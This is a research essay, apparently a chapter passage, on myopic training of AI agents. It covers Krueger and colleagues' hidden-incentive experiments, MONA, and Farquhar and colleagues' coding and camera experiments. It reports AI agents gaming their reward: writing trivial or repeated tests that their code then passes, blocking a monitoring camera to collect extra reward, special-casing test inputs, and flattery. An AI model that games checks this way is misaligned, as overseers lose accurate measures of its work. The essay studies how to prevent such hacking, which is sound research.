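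A newer result, proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), covers many more cases. It applies to algorithms with no regret. An algorithm's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model on the same data, and an algorithm has no regret if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. If we choose at random among all the models that such an algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture becomes stable. The proof makes no assumption about how the models affect the data, and it extends to settings where the data depend on the whole history of models, as in take-or-invest.

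Suppose the agent in the example has invested on k steps. With its past investments held fixed, always taking would have earned it k more, so its regret is k. A no-regret algorithm must therefore invest on a vanishing share of steps. It does not learn that investing is worthwhile, because regret compares policies only on the states that actually occurred. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes this point about prediction in general, distinguishing stability, which is judged in hindsight, from optimality, which depends on the data that other choices would have produced.

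The theorem applies to the mixture, but not necessarily to the latest model. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on only the latest data makes the forecast swing between 0 and 1 forever. Their guarantee for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, also requires a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The result is good evidence that simple learners tend towards myopia, but it does not show whether large networks do.

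Much of this research treats a stable solution as a compromise. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the stable policies that earlier methods found as suboptimal and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimum. A designer who wants a myopic agent would instead accept the loss of 2 points per step in take-or-invest to get an agent that does not try to shape its own future, and would consider an algorithm that recovered those points a failure.

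### How the algorithm assigns credit

Two algorithms can differ in this way even when they train on the same reward. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) whose forecasts influence the events it forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the coin from the previous example. One way to train it is to wait for the outcome, calculate how a slightly different forecast would have scored on that same outcome, and adjust the forecast accordingly. This calculation leaves out the forecast's effect on the coin, so training settles at the stable forecast of 0.75.

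Another method is to try out different forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well. Each forecast then affects the coin before it is scored, so training moves towards the optimum of 0.83. Policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, work like this. So does a learner that estimates each forecast's average score and chooses the forecast with the highest estimate. The published version of this work, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), proves that the first method converges to an accurate forecast if it starts close enough to one and the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough.

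The oracle influences the outcome that determines its score, so even a fully myopic oracle would gain from a misleading forecast. In take-or-invest, the benefit of investing comes one step later. A policy-gradient method with γ = 0 credits each action only with the reward from the same step. Under a fixed rule, the agent's current choice doesn't depend on whether it invested on the previous step, so the bonus adds the same average amount to the rewards for taking and investing. The bonus therefore doesn't affect the comparison between them, and the agent learns to take.

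### The hidden-incentives experiments

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners with γ = 0 behave myopically. In their prisoner's dilemma against a past self, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next by 1. An agent earns 0 per step if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Here, the incentive to cooperate should stay hidden, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

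The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that determines how likely it is to defect. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, with the discount factor γ set to 0. On its own, the algorithm passed the test, and its agents almost never learned to cooperate.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. It measured performance by the reward on the last step of the interval. Each learner still used REINFORCE with γ at 0, but many populations now learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and the intervals were short. Large populations are more likely to contain an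 unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

The selection process compares learners that have different pasts. A learner that tends to cooperate has probably cooperated on the previous step, which raises its present reward. If two learners cooperate with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their average rewards are −0.05 and −0.45. REINFORCE would push both towards defection, while selection favours the more cooperative one.

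Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when selection happens after every step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and replaces another learner with a copy of itself. On the next step the original earns −1/2, because it defected on the previous step, while the copy earns 1/2 and replaces the original. They write that this cycle then repeats, which would keep defection from taking over. But if we continue the calculation, both defectors earn −1/2 on the following step while the cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace the defectors with cooperators, and defection does not take over in this case either.

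They suspected two causes: selection over a longer period and the correlation between a learner's present policy and its past actions. To test the effect of a longer period, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1.

The same pattern appeared in a prediction task without actions or rewards. The learner predicts two random quantities that both average 0, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the immediate expected error. But if its prediction for the first exceeds 0.5, the second becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. Predicting above 0.5 therefore raises the expected squared error now by at least 0.25 and reduces the error later. Ordinary training kept both predictions near 0, while population-based training often pushed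 the first above 0.5.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of correlation by removing the selection process and using Q-learning with γ = 0. The agent then estimates only the average immediate reward of each action, and it chooses at random on one step in ten.

The agent cannot see its previous action, so its estimate for each action averages over steps that followed cooperation and steps that followed defection. If it could see its previous action, it would keep separate estimates for the two cases, and defecting would earn 1/2 more than cooperating in both. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional defections nearly always follow cooperation and earn 1/2. The estimate for defecting rises until the agent starts to prefer defecting. Its defections then mostly follow other defections and earn −1/2, so the estimate falls until the agent goes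 back to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agents cooperated most of the time, and both estimates stayed near −0.07. We can use this figure to estimate how often the agents cooperated. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so about 7 per cent of the cooperative steps followed a defection. Defecting earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, so about 57 per cent of the defections followed another defection. Over a long run, an agent switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these percentages imply that it cooperates on about 86 per cent of steps. This agrees with the 80 to 90 per cent that Krueger and colleagues observed in several of the runs.

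The calculation also shows that these agents never settled on a rule. If they had always preferred to cooperate and had defected only at random, about 5 per cent of their defections would have followed another defection. The actual figure was 57 per cent, so they must have kept changing which action they preferred. A TAM assumes that the decision rule has stopped changing, so it would leave out the cases in which this learner failed to become myopic. Ånestrand suggests treating a rule that does not converge as an ordinary variable, in effect as part of the environment.

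The agents' regret is also high. With their past actions held fixed, they would have earned 1/2 more on every cooperative step by defecting, or about 0.43 more per step on average. Farina and Perdomo's theorem therefore does not cover Q-learning with this kind of exploration. In effect, the agent treats its present action as evidence of what it did before, though only because of how it averages its rewards and not through any reasoning.

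This result depended on an unusual starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and set the initial state to cooperation. Every agent learned to defect without this preparation, but with it cooperation lasted even in runs of 50,000 steps. They did not prove that it would last indefinitely. The experiment shows that a learner with γ = 0 can cooperate for a long time, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

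Economists have found a similar effect between separate learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma whose estimates come to rise and fall together, although neither monitors the other. The paper calls this spontaneous coupling. Each learner's estimated value of defecting rises from time to time, when it defects alone and earns a high reward, but falls again once both defect. The paper also proves that above a certain rate of random exploration, the two learners have no steady state in which both learn to cooperate.

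The discount factor does affect cooperation in such games. In the simulations in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.01 made cooperation much rarer for some pay-offs. But lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 also made it much rarer, and the learning rate does not change how much weight the learner gives to the future. An observer could not tell from cooperation alone whether it came from concern for later rewards or from the size of the learning steps.

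### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which uses as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 now goes to whichever learner arrives next. A cooperating learner therefore scores lower than its rivals, and selection no longer favours cooperation. The method requires that the copies not affect each other and that there be more copies than steps between rounds of selection, so that no learner returns to a copy where it cooperated until after the next round.

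In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping also prevented any of the Q-learners from cooperating on most steps.

In Krueger and colleagues' simulation of content recommendation, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted more quickly. Context swapping made no significant difference to this drift. They think context swapping is unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the user population diverge, and a recommender that suits one copy may not suit another. Real groups of users would differ from the start, so the same problem seems likely outside the simulation.

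When the recommender's accuracy was below about 60 per cent, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The incentive to change users appeared only in the more accurate recommenders, so a test on a weak learner could miss it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the related argument that stronger policies, once deployed, may provoke larger changes in their environment, which undermines guarantees that assume the same conditions in training and in use.

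Ordinary engineering decisions can also introduce selection. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search over training settings that scores algorithms by their accumulated loss would favour those that exploit their influence on the world. Developers run such a search when they train several recommenders on immediate clicks and keep the one with the most clicks after a month. In take-or-invest, a learner that still invests on one step in ten earns 1.2 per step, while one that always takes earns 1. Choosing between them by average reward would keep the learner that had not become myopic.

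## Whether concern for the future can return through the immediate reward

A learner that settles on a myopic policy may still be of little use. In take-or-invest, it collects 2 when it could have collected 4. MONA's non-myopic approval is meant to recover the difference by including an overseer's forecast in each step's reward.

Suppose the overseer expects investing to raise the next reward by 3, and so gives it an approval of 3. At D1, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking scores 1, so the myopic agent invests. If the overseer gives no approval at D2, where the task ends, the agent takes there and collects 4. It has acted as a farsighted agent would, without giving R2 any weight. An overseer who discounted the future at γ = 0.9 would give an approval of 2.7, so the agent's choices depend on the overseer's discount rate as well as the overseer's beliefs.

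The agent follows the forecast even when the forecast is wrong. In the table, the agent always takes at D2, and the totals leave out the approval.

| Actual bonus | Approval for investing | Choice at D1 | R1 + R2 | Best possible R1 + R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | invest | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | invest | 1 | 2 |
| −10 | 3 | invest | −9 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.5 | take | 2 | 13 |

The agent would make the same choices even if it knew the overseer was mistaken, because its objective includes only the approval. If an experimenter changes the bonus but the overseer's forecasts stay the same, the agent does not react, so it passes the earlier test for myopia. If the overseer notices the change and revises the forecasts, the agent's behaviour changes too.

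### How much foresight approval can supply

An agent trained with approval can follow plans that the overseer would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues consider an approval equal to the later reward that the overseer's own policy would collect after the agent's action. They prove that an agent trained on this approval does at least as well as the overseer. For example, suppose the overseer always takes. From D2 onwards, this policy collects 4 if the agent invested at D1 and 1 if it did not. Adding the immediate reward to the approval, investing at D1 scores 0 + 4 = 4 and taking scores 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore invests, although the overseer never would, and collects 4, whereas an agent that imitated the overseer would collect 2.

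The improvement reaches only one step beyond the overseer. In the version of the task where the agent has to collect the bonus at D2, collecting gives 4 after investing and 0 otherwise, while taking gives 1. An overseer who always takes expects 1 at D2 whatever happened at D1, so investing at D1 scores 0 + 1 and taking scores 1 + 1. The agent therefore takes and misses the 4. Investing and collecting are worthwhile only in combination, and the overseer does not expect the agent to collect.

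Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps, each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. An example is blocking a camera and then collecting reward for work not done. If the overseer sees no point in blocking the camera, that step earns no approval, however much reward it would make possible later. Designers want this result when the plan is bad, but the agent loses good plans in the same way if the overseer does not understand them.

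A better forecast of later reward brings back good long-term plans, but it can also bring back bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the later reward under an optimal policy, the myopically trained agent is optimal for the whole task. In the example, investing would now earn an approval of 4, so the agent would invest and then collect. But if the highest-scoring policy includes blocking the camera, approval this accurate would also favor blocking it.

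### Ngo's argument

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training on such approval creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. Filan (2025), in an interview with David Lindner, who helped develop MONA, explains the argument with a system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the book it will lead to. That book may contain pro-AI propaganda, and the overseer may still like it, either because the propaganda persuades them or because the book seems likely to sell. The overseer then rewards the first step of a manipulative plan, even though the agent optimises only one paragraph at a time.

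The mathematics supports part of this. Let M(s, a) be any score that a myopic agent maximises, approval included. We can always construct an ordinary reward that gives a farsighted agent the same preferences:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. In take-or-invest with an approval of 3, M is 1 for taking at D1 and 3 for investing. The best score at D2 is 1 after taking and 4 after investing. With γ = 1, the constructed reward at D1 is 1 − 1 = 0 for taking and 3 − 4 = −1 for investing. The last step has no successor, so its reward equals M. A farsighted agent then expects 0 + 1 = 1 from taking and −1 + 4 = 3 from investing, which are the scores we started with. Whether the training algorithm looks ahead therefore does not by itself settle which behaviour earns the most.

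The match no longer holds if the agent can alter the reward signal. If an action at D1 would corrupt the record so that the next reward reads 100, a farsighted agent gains from taking it, while a myopic agent gains only if the overseer approves of it. Mistakes in the reward also affect the two agents differently. If some state wrongly gives a reward of 50, a farsighted agent with γ = 0.9 values it at about 17 from ten steps away, and so has a reason to head for it. A myopic agent has no such reason until it is one step away, unless the overseer has looked ahead to the same state and made the same mistake.

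Ngo's argument relies on that exception, and Lindner accepts it. He told Filan that a policy that hacks over many steps could be optimal under MONA, but training is much less likely to find it. In his view, the argument assumes a model that already plans ahead and works against its overseers. A model without such plans would have to come across the first step of one and earn more approval for it than for an ordinary step. Steps that prepare a reward hack tend to look strange to an overseer, who only has to score them slightly lower than ordinary steps.

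Filan answers with a story in which no planning is needed. A system makes chemicals for a person to judge, and one of them happens to be mildly toxic in a way that feels pleasant. The person foresees enjoying the chemical and approving of it later, so they approve now. The next batch is a little more toxic, and the approval rises again. Lindner does not object to the story itself. He thinks the later outcome has leaked into the approval, and that this leakage is a matter of degree.

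They then work out when it does harm. An overseer who does not notice that an action leads to high reward gives it no extra approval, and one who sees both the reward and the bad way it will come about rejects the action. The danger comes from an overseer who correctly foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thinks this is uncommon when someone thinks a plan through, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it. Filan adds the case of an agent that hands its task to a company or a computer program, where the overseer can tell that the company will meet its target but not how. Lindner says he has no general way to design approval that avoids this.

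Training on approval may also shape what a model comes to want. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals, even through short episodes, makes them more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode. Non-myopic approval is training of this kind, since its purpose is to make a one-step learner act for the long run. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" instilled by its developers might pursue reward hacks that its training never directly encouraged.

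Ngo is right about the best possible policy, as the proof about ideal approval confirms. Lindner's reply is about which policies training will reach. That depends on the overseer, the task and the model's initial behavior, so the reply needs to be tested with experiments.

### Predicted clicks and learned approval

An earlier dispute about recommender systems shows how a forecast can reintroduce an incentive that the diagram appears to exclude. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a system chooses posts to show a user, the posts change the user's opinions, and the system earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to suit the user's interests without making the user more extreme and so easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the new diagram, no path runs from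 the user's changed opinions to the utility, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them.

Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Suppose a plain post brings 5 clicks over the following week, while a provocative post brings 7, of which 4 come from the user's existing interests and 3 come from hardening the user's opinions. A predictor trained on past users' behavior will forecast these totals, so the system will choose the provocative post. If past users had not changed their opinions, the predictor would have forecast 4 clicks for that post, and the system would have chosen the plain one.

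The system's policy thus depends on how posts change people, even though this user's changed opinions have no effect on its reward. In a diagram with mechanism variables, a path runs from the way users change, through the way the reward is calculated, to the policy. Kenton and colleagues read this path as a sign of goal-directed influence. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different predictor that leaves out the effect of changed opinions, as a path-specific objective does. That predictor would forecast 4 clicks for the provocative post. The original diagram is the same for both predictors, so it doesn't show which one the designers have built.

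Rewarding a system for predicted clicks rather than actual ones still removes its incentive to look for new ways to manipulate the user, although it can repeat manipulation already present in its data. Suppose that a new kind of post would sway this user strongly, but nobody has ever shown one. A system rewarded for actual clicks could increase its reward by discovering this, while a system rewarded for predicted clicks would not unless the predictor happened to guess the effect.

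The same reasoning applies to approval. Suppose the overseer in take-or-invest records the return on each past investment and sets its approval of investing to the average. With a bonus of 3, the approval settles at 3, and if the bonus rises to 12, the approval gradually rises towards 12. A path now runs from the mechanism of R2 through the approval to the rule for D1. The agent still has the utility nodes of a myopic agent, but the system as a whole adapts to later reward, as the actor did when it followed the critic's estimates.

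It is not always a fault for past outcomes to influence an overseer's approval. Nearly every competent overseer has learned from experience what tends to work, and an approval that ignored all experience would be useless. The important question is which outcomes can raise the approval. An average of past outcomes counts a bonus that the agent got by blocking a camera as fully as one it earned. An overseer who approves an action only when they can see why it helps would leave out the bonus from blocking the camera. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude several existing methods that automatically generate feedback on single steps from the outcome of the whole task.

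### The coding experiment

To test whether myopic training prevents multi-step reward hacking, Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a problem, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. A separate, fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness. The scorer's instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered, so the agent could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivially easy.

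The score for test quality counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests passed. An agent that scored zero for quality would therefore lose only 0.1, and its total score would still rise if easier tests raised the pass rate by more than ten percentage points. An agent that wrote correct but trivial tests might lose less than 0.1 for quality.

Both training methods used the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning passed the reward for the program back to the step in which the agent wrote the tests. For MONA, the researchers split each run into two one-step episodes before updating the model, so the reward for the program could not reinforce the choice of tests. The score for the tests served as the approval. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds for each method.

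The ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents, but they wrote worse programs, which did badly on the thorough held-out tests. Both kinds of agent improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, though the ordinary agents were already writing narrower tests. For a problem about changing letters in every word of a text, one ordinary agent tested nothing longer than a single word, while a MONA agent included whole sentences.

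After about 500 steps, the ordinary agents were clearly cheating. Asked to sort a list, one of them wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out that call shortens the program by eight characters, and the ordinary agent could gain the resulting 0.016 in reward because it had chosen the tests. Later in training, the ordinary agent repeated one test and wrote programs that always returned the same value.

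The ordinary agents had also received feedback on their first step, so rewarding individual steps did not prevent the hack when training summed the rewards.

Filan questions how much of the result is due to myopia. If the first reward measured only correctness, trivial tests would score as well as good ones, and myopic training would give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner agrees, although he would not expect the agent to start with trivial tests. He suspects that the model scoring the tests also favoured more varied ones without being told to, and says that the team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness. But the ordinary and MONA agents had the same scorer, and only the ordinary ones learned to cheat. Myopia thus explains why the MONA agents gained nothing by making the tests easy, but they wrote good tests partly because of the scorer and the model's existing habits.

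The set-up was also artificial in that the researchers told Gemini it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They did this to leave room for improvement, because Gemini could already solve such problems. They believe the prompt subtly affected what Gemini explored and learned.

### The camera experiment

Training language models on long tasks was too expensive, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a small simulated world. An agent moves on a grid, usually four squares by four, that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. It receives a reward of 1 for each box pushed into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

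The hack increases the agent's total reward whenever the agent has time to complete it. The second box adds 1 to that total, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so extra moves can never reduce it by more than 0.5. An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore block the camera.

The researchers set the approval for each position to the total reward that a policy behaving as intended would go on to earn from there. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box and did not hack. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often.

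The researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. With more noise, the one-step agent completed the task less reliably, and the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without any hacking. An agent with no approval also needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but it avoided the hack better than one with very noisy approval. These results are what one would expect if myopia prevents the hack, approval makes the agent competent, and a bad forecast from the overseer does some harm of its own.

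Myopic training might have worked only because the agent never came across the hack. To check, the researchers used MONA to train a neural network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. They show only the best of three runs, but report that the other two were similar. This is the clearest evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces, as well as which behaviour the agent tries.

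In another version, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the further ahead the agent could look without learning the hack. A designer who knew the length of the shortest hack could set the horizon just below it. But nobody would know that length for a real task, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

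Random noise is also a mild kind of error, because it raises approval in some positions and lowers it in others, regardless of what the agent wants. The overseer in Ngo's argument makes mistakes that all favour the same plan, and the camera experiment has no such overseer.

### Approval taken from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which approval favours the hack. In a separate task about loan applications, ordinary training produced multi-step reward hacking. MONA prevented it, but the hacking returned once approval depended on outcomes.

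One way to base approval on outcomes is to have an agent with a frozen policy finish the task after each action, and to use its final reward as the approval. This stops the agent in training from cooperating with its own later self, which makes the method look safe, but the agent can still act to increase the frozen agent's reward. In the version of take-or-invest where the bonus has to be collected, suppose the frozen agent collects whenever it can. It then gets 4 after an investment and 1 otherwise. Investing at D1 scores 0 + 4 and taking scores 1 + 1, so the myopic agent invests. Investing had no such advantage under the overseer who always takes.

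The designer therefore chooses how far approval depends on outcomes. The table lists the options that Farquhar and colleagues describe, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns no plan that the overseer could not finish |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
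| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may foresee a reward hack that the overseer does not recognise |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Training rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

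The coding experiment used the second kind, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. People can often judge a plan they could not have produced. Ngo's argument is strongest towards the bottom of the table, where the forecast is accurate because someone or something has already played out the future. Near the top, it applies only when the overseer imagines the reward but misses how the agent will obtain it.

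### Single steps and lost performance

MONA does not address reward hacking that takes a single step. In the coding experiment, an agent with good tests could still write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that the penalty for long programs limited it. Flattery is another example, since a chatbot can please a user with one untrue answer. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval for its present action, for example by persuading the overseer that the action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it may improve the overseer's forecast, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this also makes single-step hacking more likely.

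They consider a single step easier to oversee than many, because it gives the agent fewer ways to mislead and less chance to reach situations that the overseer does not understand. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not undo. For example, an overseer might judge an agent's approach to a research task after an hour, instead of judging the result after a day. He regards the usual training of chatbots on human feedback as already close to MONA, because it typically optimises one response at a time.

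The other drawback is performance. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and in 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct. Their example of what it might lose is move 37 by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it baffled strong players, so an overseer could hardly have approved of it in advance.

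Filan thinks the example is less damaging than it seems. Lee studied the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators appeared to grasp its point once they had seen it. Some openings that Go programs discovered were harder to appreciate, but he believes looking about ten moves ahead was often enough, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Lindner says a group of experts debating the move might well have approved of it. He claims that MONA could go well beyond human ability, but not that it would match the best that ordinary training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

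We cannot tell from the existing experiments how far concern for the future can return through the immediate reward. In the coding and camera tasks the measured reward was wrong, so an agent that pursued it less effectively did better by the designers' standards. Where the reward is right, as in Go, myopia can only reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this but always went back to competing, and they also competed under MONA. Ordinary training therefore produced no multi-step hack for MONA to prevent.

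Lindner describes the published tasks as deliberately simple models of particular failures and says that nobody would build a coding agent that way. His team began with more complex settings, but the language models of the time explored too poorly to be trained on them. By June 2025 he thought such work would be much easier, and he wanted to see MONA tested on realistic agents and on models that reason at length before they answer. Filan proposes a cleaner measurement, which is to train a Go program by MONA, using a good amateur's judgement of each position as the approval, and see how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. The proof guarantees that an ideally trained program would be no weaker than the amateur.

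## What tests can establish about a trained system

The ideal test for myopia requires retraining the network with different bonuses, which someone who receives a finished network usually cannot do. They can still watch how it behaves, give it new tasks, examine its internal activity or, if it is a language model, tell it that the pay-offs have changed.

Watching a trained system in a single environment tells us the least. When the bonus in take-or-invest is 3, every agent with γ below 1/3 takes at every step, as a myopic agent does, so from this behavior we can conclude at most that γ is below 1/3. Even that conclusion assumes we know what the agent values and that it chooses well.

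### Recovering a discount factor from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, which requires a model of how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes one of the most common models, Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to

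exp(βQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally, and β controls how reliably the agent picks the better action. The model fixes γ in advance, so only the reward is left to infer.

Suppose instead that we know the rewards and want to find γ. At D1 in take-or-invest, investing is better than taking by 3γ − 1. An agent with γ = 0.2 and β = 1 therefore invests about 40 per cent of the time. So does a myopic agent with β = 0.4, because the difference in value between the actions is larger for it but has less effect on its choices. We can tell the two agents apart at D2. Nothing later depends on that decision, so taking is better by 1 for both, and the first agent invests 27 per cent of the time while the second still invests 40 per cent. But this comparison works only if each agent's β is the same at both steps.

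*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) presents a method for inferring how a person discounts the future when the reward is known. The method assumes that the person chooses optimally, and it uses the moments when they switch actions. Both actions must be equally good at those moments, so the method looks for the discount function that brings their values closest together. In take-or-invest, an agent switches when the bonus reaches 1/γ, so the switching point gives γ directly. A myopic agent would never switch in this task, so the method would have no data to fit.

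An agent may also value a bonus point differently from a point earned by taking. If it values a bonus point c times as much, it switches when the bonus reaches 1/(cγ). A switch at 2.5 could then mean γ = 0.4 and c = 1, or γ = 0.8 and c = 0.5. We can tell these apart by delaying the bonus by one more step. The first agent would then switch at 6.25 and the second at 3.125. In each case, dividing 2.5 by the new switching point gives γ.

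This calculation assumes that each extra step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Suppose an agent instead weights rewards one, two and three steps away by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and so switches at bonuses of 2, 3 and 4. The first two switches suggest that γ = 2/3, which would put the third at 4.5. We therefore need at least three delays to notice that the assumption is wrong.

If we know nothing about the rewards, behaviour in one environment cannot identify γ. An agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 invests at D1 about 85 per cent of the time. A myopic agent would do the same if its immediate reward were −1.7 for taking and 0 for investing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which the reward can be identified exactly. The condition requires us to know some policy whose expected reward is zero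 in every state. But this doesn't help if γ is also unknown. For a Boltzmann-type agent that also accounts for the randomness of its later choices, we can pick any γ of at least 0 and less than 1 and calculate a reward that meets the condition and explains the same behaviour.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives forecasting behaviour in a new environment as one purpose of inferring rewards. The competing explanations make different predictions once the environment changes. Without the bonus, the farsighted agent would invest only 27 per cent of the time, while the myopic agent with the strange reward would still invest 85 per cent. We therefore need to vary the bonus, as in the earlier test for myopia. This requires no retraining if the agent sees a different bonus in each episode.

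### What competence reveals about knowledge

An agent that ignores the bonus may not know about it. *General agents contain world models* proves that we can find out what some agents know about their environment from how well they carry out instructions.

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

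An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if its chance of achieving any goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Theorem 1 states that if n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 101 and at most 0.01 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

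The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely investing is to produce a bonus, and the true probability is 0.7. We give the agent the goal of investing ten times and correctly signaling, with its first action, whether it will get at most k bonuses or more than k. It cannot influence how many bonuses it gets, so it does best by betting on the likelier outcome. The chance of at most 6 bonuses is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. As we raise k from 0, an optimal agent therefore switches to betting on "at most k" at k = 7, and we estimate the probability as 7/10.

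A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may accept a bet that is only half as likely to succeed as the alternative. In the example, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so our estimate would lie between 0.6 and 0.8. More trials narrow this range but require deeper goals, since n trials need a depth of 2n + 1. The proof needs the agent to be competent only at these bets, not at every goal of that depth.

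### The theorem for myopic agents

Theorem 2, mentioned earlier, shows that if an agent is optimal for every next-step goal, its policy gives no bounds on any transition probability other than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

For each set of states, the agent picks the action most likely to lead there. If all actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities were. The policy we observe is therefore compatible with an environment in which p has any value from 0 to 1.

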